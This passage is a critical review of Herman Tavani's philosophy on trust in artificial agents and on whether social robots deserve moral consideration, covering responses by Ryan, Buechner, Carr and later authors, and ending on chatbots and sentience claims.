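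Ryan limits his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. He finds that these systems lack feeling and responsibility, which are not skills, so greater capability alone would not exempt a system from his argument.

Buechner had replied a few months earlier to a similar objection, that people merely expect an artificial agent to do things, as they expect dough to rise. He answered that people in a zone of default trust have normative expectations of "generic" others whom they do not know, and that their trust can spread to the artificial agents in the zone. This answers part of Ryan's case. The airline example concerns trust in an institution, but passengers on the subway platform trust one another, so default trust can extend to individuals.

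But the other passengers are people, and a passenger who gets shoved can blame whoever did it. Buechner needs to show that a program can take the place of one of those strangers, but he puts off describing how trust spreads to programs until another paper. Without that step, Ryan has the stronger argument about individual machines. The model works better for institutions, because it explains why the woman who never received her camera would be right to resent the marketplace, and Ryan does not deny that people can trust companies.

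### Carr's objections

Lloyd Carr, who taught philosophy at Rivier with Tavani, is a friendlier critic. In *Trust*, an undated paper on the different kinds of trust, he agrees that people can trust machines and that trust can extend through a whole setting. Unlike Tavani, he defines trust as a decision in which a person expects another agent to do something because she believes it is trustworthy enough. He also denies that trusting someone creates an obligation. On this view, a patient can trust a surgical robot even though the robot cannot have duties, so Carr does not need the troublesome second condition. The drawback is that his account looks more like the reliance that Ryan describes.

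Carr also explains differently how trust spreads. He imagines an astronaut on the International Space Station who trusts the people and systems she deals with directly. Her trust extends to remote ones along chains of cause and dependence. If she trusts the water supply, for example, she also trusts whatever it needs to work. Her trust does not extend to her electric toothbrush, because nothing else depends on it. This account is more precise than saying that trust diffuses through a zone, and it would fit the camera purchase well, since the chain there runs from the woman's program to the one that holds her money.

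He has three objections to default trust. First, for most people, most of the time, the world is not safe enough for trust to be the default. The poor, people who face prejudice and people in violent neighbourhoods have to stay on their guard. Second, a default should need no justification, yet Buechner and Tavani justify theirs as a fitting response to a safe environment. Third, a normative expectation cannot arise without thought, as a default disposition does.

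The third objection is the least convincing. People on a platform rarely think about whether a stranger might push them, but they would be outraged if one did, and that outrage is good evidence that they had a normative expectation. The second seems to confuse the truster with the philosopher, who can explain why a habit is reasonable even though the person who has it never asks. The first is more serious because it limits where the model applies, though it does not refute the model, which needs only some zones of default trust. An online marketplace full of fraudulent sellers would not be such a zone, and a buyer there would be wise to check every step. Carr was not always so far from his colleagues on this. In another paper, titled *Trust*, he accepted their definition of trust as a disposition for the purposes of his argument.

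### Buechner's addition of self-trust

In his 2020 paper Buechner added two conditions to the original five. The sixth applies the first five to A's relation to herself, and under the seventh she has self-trust when she meets them. He reasoned that someone who cannot count on her own future self to carry out her plans has no basis for counting on anyone else. She also needs to trust her own judgement to decide who deserves her trust.

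The addition draws on an old dispute about personal identity. Derek Parfit argued that there is no lasting self beyond the connections between a person's mental states, such as her memories and intentions. Buechner argues that because these connections can weaken, a person who accepted Parfit's view could not be sure that her later self would be the same person, and so could not trust it. He concludes that trust requires a "substantial" self, one that persists through change. He considers it an open question whether a computer could have such a self, perhaps as hard as whether a computer could be conscious. He conjectures that an artificial agent might not need a substantial self if it had the concept of one and could reason competently with it.

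Buechner applies the problem to networks of artificial agents. If engineers repair several agents that have broken down, and there is no fact about which repaired agent is which, somebody has to decide by convention. He doubts that a person can hold an agent to an expectation when its identity is decided that way. This is a real difficulty for software, which people can copy, merge and restore from a backup. If the woman's buying program crashed and the company restored it from last week's copy, it would be unclear whether the restored program had ever undertaken to keep her limit secret.

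The argument against Parfit is less persuasive. Philosophers who accept his view presumably still trust their friends, and they can expect enough continuity over the next few years to make plans. It is also unclear why the new conditions should affect whether people can trust machines. They apply to the one who trusts, so a person with ordinary self-trust could meet them while trusting a program that had no self. Buechner gets a stronger result by treating trust as reciprocal, with expectations on both sides. The original five conditions do not require this, and Carr rejects it because a passenger can trust an autopilot that cannot trust anyone.

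## His argument that social robots can deserve moral consideration

In April 2018 Tavani published "Can Social Robots Qualify for Moral Consideration?" in the journal *Information*. He argues that some of them can, because they are moral patients, beings that people can wrong. He divides the question of whether robots should have rights into five: which robots, which rights, what would qualify a robot, whether it would have to be a moral agent, and which ethical theory supports the answer. His textbook applies standard ethical theories to most problems in computing, but here he draws on Hans Jonas, who thought those theories were no longer adequate for modern technology.

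### Which robots, and which rights?

Tavani limits his argument to social robots, as defined by Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A social robot has a body, acts autonomously and interacts with people socially. Examples include Paro, a robotic baby seal, and Aibo, a robotic dog. The definition excludes industrial robots, most service robots and programs without a body, which Tavani calls "softbots".

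Darling concedes that Paro and a toaster are both physical devices that perform a function. But the toaster's designers only wanted it to make toast, while Paro's designers wanted a companion, and people respond accordingly. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that some owners in Japan held funerals for their older Aibos when Sony stopped supporting them.

On the second question, Tavani asks whether robots deserve moral consideration, meaning that people owe them some moral regard. He prefers this to asking whether robots have rights, because "rights" can mean legal, moral or civil rights, and philosophers disagree about where rights come from. The debate over robot rights was lively when he wrote, since Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia in October 2017 and the European Union was considering a legal status for robots.

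Tavani gives three reasons for asking whether robots deserve moral consideration rather than whether they have rights. Moral consideration comes in degrees, whereas a robot either has a right or does not. People discussing rights focus on the robot's characteristics, while people discussing moral consideration often focus on how humans feel about the robot. And some people who would reject any new rights for non-humans might accept the milder claim that robots deserve moral consideration.

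The first reason is useful, though rights are not quite all or nothing either, since a being can have some and lack others. The second fits badly with the rest of the paper, because Tavani later rejects two ethical theories for not focusing on the robot itself. He admits that the change may look like "kicking the can down the road", and it does postpone the hard part, explaining why people would owe Paro some regard and a toaster none.

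### The property account and the relational account

Most philosophers think that a being deserves moral consideration because of some property it has, such as consciousness, rationality or sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences). Tavani has three objections to this "property account". Its supporters disagree about which property matters. Even if they agreed, they could not easily show that a robot had it, since philosophers struggle to prove even that other people have minds. And some people, such as comatose patients, may have lost the property but still deserve moral consideration.

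Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, also raises the first two objections. According to Schröder's *Robots and Rights* (2021), Coeckelbergh adds that the property account cannot draw sharp boundaries between kinds of entities.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* replies to the philosopher John Danaher, who would give moral consideration to any robot that consistently behaved like a being with moral status. It argues that a robot's construction is evidence about what it can feel. People can infer that a real dog feels pain because it shares an evolutionary history with them and has a similar enough brain. A robot dog has no nerves. Nobody can be certain in either case, but the evidence is much better for the real dog, which weakens the objection about other minds.

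Coeckelbergh's alternative is the "relational account". *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) traces the term "social-relational" in this debate to his 2010 paper on robot rights. He argued there that people should stop asking what a robot is and consider how it appears to them when they deal with it. In a passage headed *Towards a social-relational approach*, he locates moral significance in the relation between person and robot rather than in either alone.

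Tavani objects that some important relations do not depend on appearance, since people can trust programs that have no physical form. This seems to misread Coeckelbergh, who uses "appearance" to mean how a thing shows itself in experience, not just how it looks. A program that buys things for its owner, for example, appears to the owner through its messages and results. Tavani raises a stronger objection when he asks which relations count, because people have some kind of relation with almost everything they use.

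He also reports a worry raised by Anne Gerdes, a philosopher at the University of Southern Denmark, that people who treat robots as if they had feelings may start to believe they do, and may even come to prefer robots to other people. Another difficulty is that the way people relate to a being can itself be wrong. Slaveholders related to slaves as property, and a critic needs some standard outside that relationship to condemn it.

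Tavani concludes that neither account is adequate. He takes from Gerdes the sensible point that the faults of one do not prove the other.

### Why a robot need not be a moral agent

Tavani's answer to the fourth question lets him avoid the dispute over artificial moral agents. To deserve moral consideration, a robot would only have to be a moral patient, as young children and animals are.

This is the most secure step in the paper, but it only removes an objection. Tavani still needs a reason to think that any robot is a moral patient, and he looks for one in the arguments made for animals. Many defenders of animals follow the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who based moral consideration on the capacity to suffer, regardless of the ability to reason. By the same reasoning, a robot that could suffer would deserve moral consideration.

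Tavani then considers robots that only appear to suffer. His example is David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, who behaves as though he has emotions and feels pain. Tavani thinks it reasonable "to at least consider" whether people would owe such a robot something. The property account would give David moral consideration if he really is sentient, and a view close to the relational account would give it because he seems sentient. Tavani has just found both accounts inadequate, so his argument depends heavily on his fifth answer.

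### Kant, Levinas or Jonas

As Tavani read them, two other writers had already argued that social robots deserve moral consideration as moral patients. Gerdes drew on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have duties to one another but only duties "with regard to" animals. Kant held that a man who shoots a faithful old dog does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity. Gerdes extended this reasoning to robots.

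This probably does not make her Tavani's ally. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, list her among the scholars who argue against moral consideration for machines because of its possible effects on human society. The Kantian view allows both readings, since under it cruelty to a robot can be forbidden even though no one can wrong the robot itself.

David Gunkel, of Northern Illinois University, draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when a person meets the face of another and has to respond before knowing what sort of being the other is. Gunkel argues that this "Other" could include a machine, and writes of seeing the "faceplate" of a social robot. But he concedes that for Levinas the Other was always human.

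Tavani rejects Kant's theory because it doesn't include duties owed to the robot itself, and Levinas's because it doesn't explicitly cover non-human things. He also rejects utilitarian and virtue-based arguments because they would protect robots only for the sake of society or people's characters. He turns instead to Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

Jonas was a student of Martin Heidegger, who held that to be human is already to be involved with one's surroundings, a condition he called "being-in-the-world". Jonas added that this world is now a technological one. He also thought that older ethics dealt mainly with people living at the same time and close to one another. In his view, people can now harm future generations and the whole of nature through nuclear weapons and pollution, so ethics has to include future generations and nature as new objects of responsibility. Tavani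 proposes to include social robots as well.

His argument consists of three shorter ones, each of which uses the conclusion of the one before:

1. People have direct moral obligations to one another.
2. Human existence is being-in-the-world.
3. So people have direct obligations to human beings-in-the-world.
4. Being-in-the-world is now being-in-the-technological-world.
5. So people have direct obligations to being-in-the-technological-world.
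6. Social robots are a growing part of the technological world.
7. So people have direct obligations to social robots.

### Carr's version and the difficulty he found

The argument comes from Lloyd Carr, Tavani's colleague at Rivier and a critic of his account of trust. Carr took several courses with Jonas at the New School in New York in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Tavani urged him to write up his thoughts, and in February 2018 Carr posted them as *On What Grounds Might We Have Moral Obligations to Robots?*, which sets out the argument in seven steps. Tavani used the argument with Carr's permission and credited him.

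Carr called his paper a preliminary sketch and was less committed to the argument than Tavani was. He discussed it as one of four possible grounds for obligations to robots, along with their similarity to people, their value, and the way people perceive them. He had in mind only a modest obligation not to intentionally damage a social robot without a good enough reason.

His seven steps also lack the word "direct", which Tavani added. The addition matters because directness is supposed to make the argument better than Gerdes's, but nothing in the later steps supports it.

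Carr found a tension in the argument, in which social robots are both tools and independent beings. In Jonas's framework, technology is like a vast set of tools that increases human power, and social robots have moral status because they belong to it. But engineers design social robots to act independently, and Carr thinks a robot needs this autonomy to have moral status at all. Carr doubted that limiting the autonomy would help, because a military drone restricted to options within its mission would still choose among them without human control.

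Tavani's paper does not address this. He could have replied that something can be both helpful and autonomous, as a nurse is. But a nurse's moral status does not come from being helpful, whereas a robot's, on this argument, does seem to come from what it adds to human power. Tavani claims as a virtue of Jonas's framework that robots qualify for moral consideration independently of what they can do for people, yet he also emphasises that they give people new powers to act. He distinguishes enhancing human nature from merely serving human ends, but in both cases the robot matters because of what it does for people.

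### From people to the things around them

A more basic problem is that the argument changes what the obligations are owed to. In step 3, they are owed to human beings who live in a world. Step 5 omits the word "human", and the obligations are owed to a way of existing in a technological world. By step 7, they are owed to particular objects in that world.

A doctor has direct obligations to a patient. If the patient depends on a dialysis machine, the doctor must therefore keep it in good order, but neglecting it would wrong the patient, not the machine. The doctor's duty concerning the machine is indirect, and Tavani wanted to improve on this kind of duty.

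A follower of Heidegger might object that this example separates the patient too neatly from her world. But even if people have obligations to the whole of human life in its technological setting, they do not necessarily have obligations to each part of it, just as a duty to a city does not imply a duty to each of its lamp posts. If obligations did pass from the whole to its important parts, people would have obligations to power stations and nuclear weapons before social robots, since both matter far more to the technological world than robotic seals do. It would be strange to conclude from Jonas that people have direct obligations to nuclear weapons.

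Jonas's own examples suggest a different conclusion. Future generations and nature need moral protection because technology endangers them, and neither is itself a technology. His philosophy of life is also an awkward basis for the moral standing of machines. *The body social* quotes his view that a living thing's identity is "its own continuous achievement", because an organism has to keep renewing itself from new material to exist. Paro, by contrast, would still be the same robot after a year switched off.

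### Would it cover toasters?

Tavani anticipated part of this objection after an anonymous reviewer worried that his argument might include everything in the technological world. He replied that it covers only "social robots that can also qualify as moral patients". He added that other things might qualify one day, but on other grounds.

This restriction keeps toasters out, but it means that Jonas's framework adds little. If the argument applies only to robots that are already moral patients, something else must have shown that people can wrong them, and the only candidate in the paper is real or apparent sentience. Once that is established, the seven-step argument isn't needed to show that people owe the robots something. If Jonas's framework is instead what makes a robot a moral patient, the restriction excludes nothing, because a toaster is also part of the technological world.

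Tavani's argument would be easier to defend if he used Jonas only as a reason to extend ethics beyond dealings between living people, and used sentience to determine which new candidates deserve moral consideration. But anyone who accepts that animals are moral patients already accepts that extension, and using sentience as the test returns to the property account.

Some philosophers would reject even this. According to Nyholm and colleagues, Vincent Müller thinks that people can wrong a robot's owner but can no more wrong the robot itself than they can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

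### How later authors have used the paper

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) cite Tavani's paper when they set out the debate in *Sympathy for Dolores*. They cite Carr's paper for the point that dealing with robots may involve obligations, though they add that these need not be obligations to the robots. They agree with Tavani that robots can deserve moral consideration without having rights, but they defend this view with virtue ethics, one of the approaches he had rejected.

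Cappuccio and colleagues argue that people who abuse a social robot strengthen their own cruel habits, because they respond to the robot as a kind of "pseudo-person". People do not respond to toasters in this way, so this view can exclude toasters from moral consideration without relying on sentience. It also covers the simple robots that exist today.

But it confirms Tavani's complaint about virtue ethics. They would condemn a man who tortures robots for pleasure, but would judge differently a man who did the same things in supervised therapy to overcome violent tendencies. Both men treat the robots the same way, so the objection cannot be that someone has wronged a robot. They still call social robots moral patients, but in a weaker sense than Tavani needs.

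Harris and Anthis reviewed 294 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. They write that Tavani's discussion of "being-in-the-technological-world" arguably offers an alternative moral framework, but that other scholars have cited it less than the work of Coeckelbergh, Gunkel or Floridi. They also cite him on whether "rights" is the best term.

Tavani's conclusion was fairly common among these publications, though his argument for it was unusual. Harris and Anthis scored 192 of them from 1 (strongly against moral consideration) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the average was 3.8. However, many writers expected only future machines to qualify, and they mentioned sentience or consciousness most often as the criterion. The search would also have missed scholars who thought the subject too absurd to write about.

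Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, the three writers whose views Tavani compared, later wrote *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022) together. In it, they still leave open when, if ever, robots and other AI systems would need moral or legal standing.

### Chatbots and software agents

Tavani left out software without a body to postpone the question of whether it deserves moral consideration, and he gave no reason to think that a body matters morally. The omission has become more important because far more people now talk to chatbots than own social robots.

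None of the seven steps requires a body. Programs that write, buy and negotiate for people are at least as significant a part of the technological world as social robots, so step 6 is true of them too. Excluding them is harder to justify given Tavani's own work on trust, which allows that people can have trust relationships with programs.

Restricting the argument to moral patients does not clearly exclude chatbots either. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a sentient person entitled to rights. If apparent feeling is enough, a chatbot that describes its distress in fluent English has a better claim to moral consideration than Paro. But such descriptions are poor evidence of feeling. As Nyholm and colleagues explain, a language model produces the words it calculates are most likely to come next, based on a vast amount of human writing.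 People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing could describe distress whether or not it felt any.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) moves further from Tavani's starting point. It observes that supporters and sceptics of moral status for AI mostly agree that sentience is the central issue, but it instead emphasises that current systems can reason, plan, cooperate, reflect on moral questions (including their own standing) and act on their reflections. If abilities like these counted, a software agent would have a stronger claim to moral consideration than a robotic pet, yet Tavani's definition would have excluded the software agent.

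*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends switching off a machine that seems sentient, as its title indicates. If a company wanted to shut down a chatbot whose users believed it had feelings, Tavani's paper would not settle what the company should do, but his distinction between agents and patients would help frame the question. The company would need to find out whether shutting down the chatbot could wrong it, not whether the chatbot could be to blame for anything.
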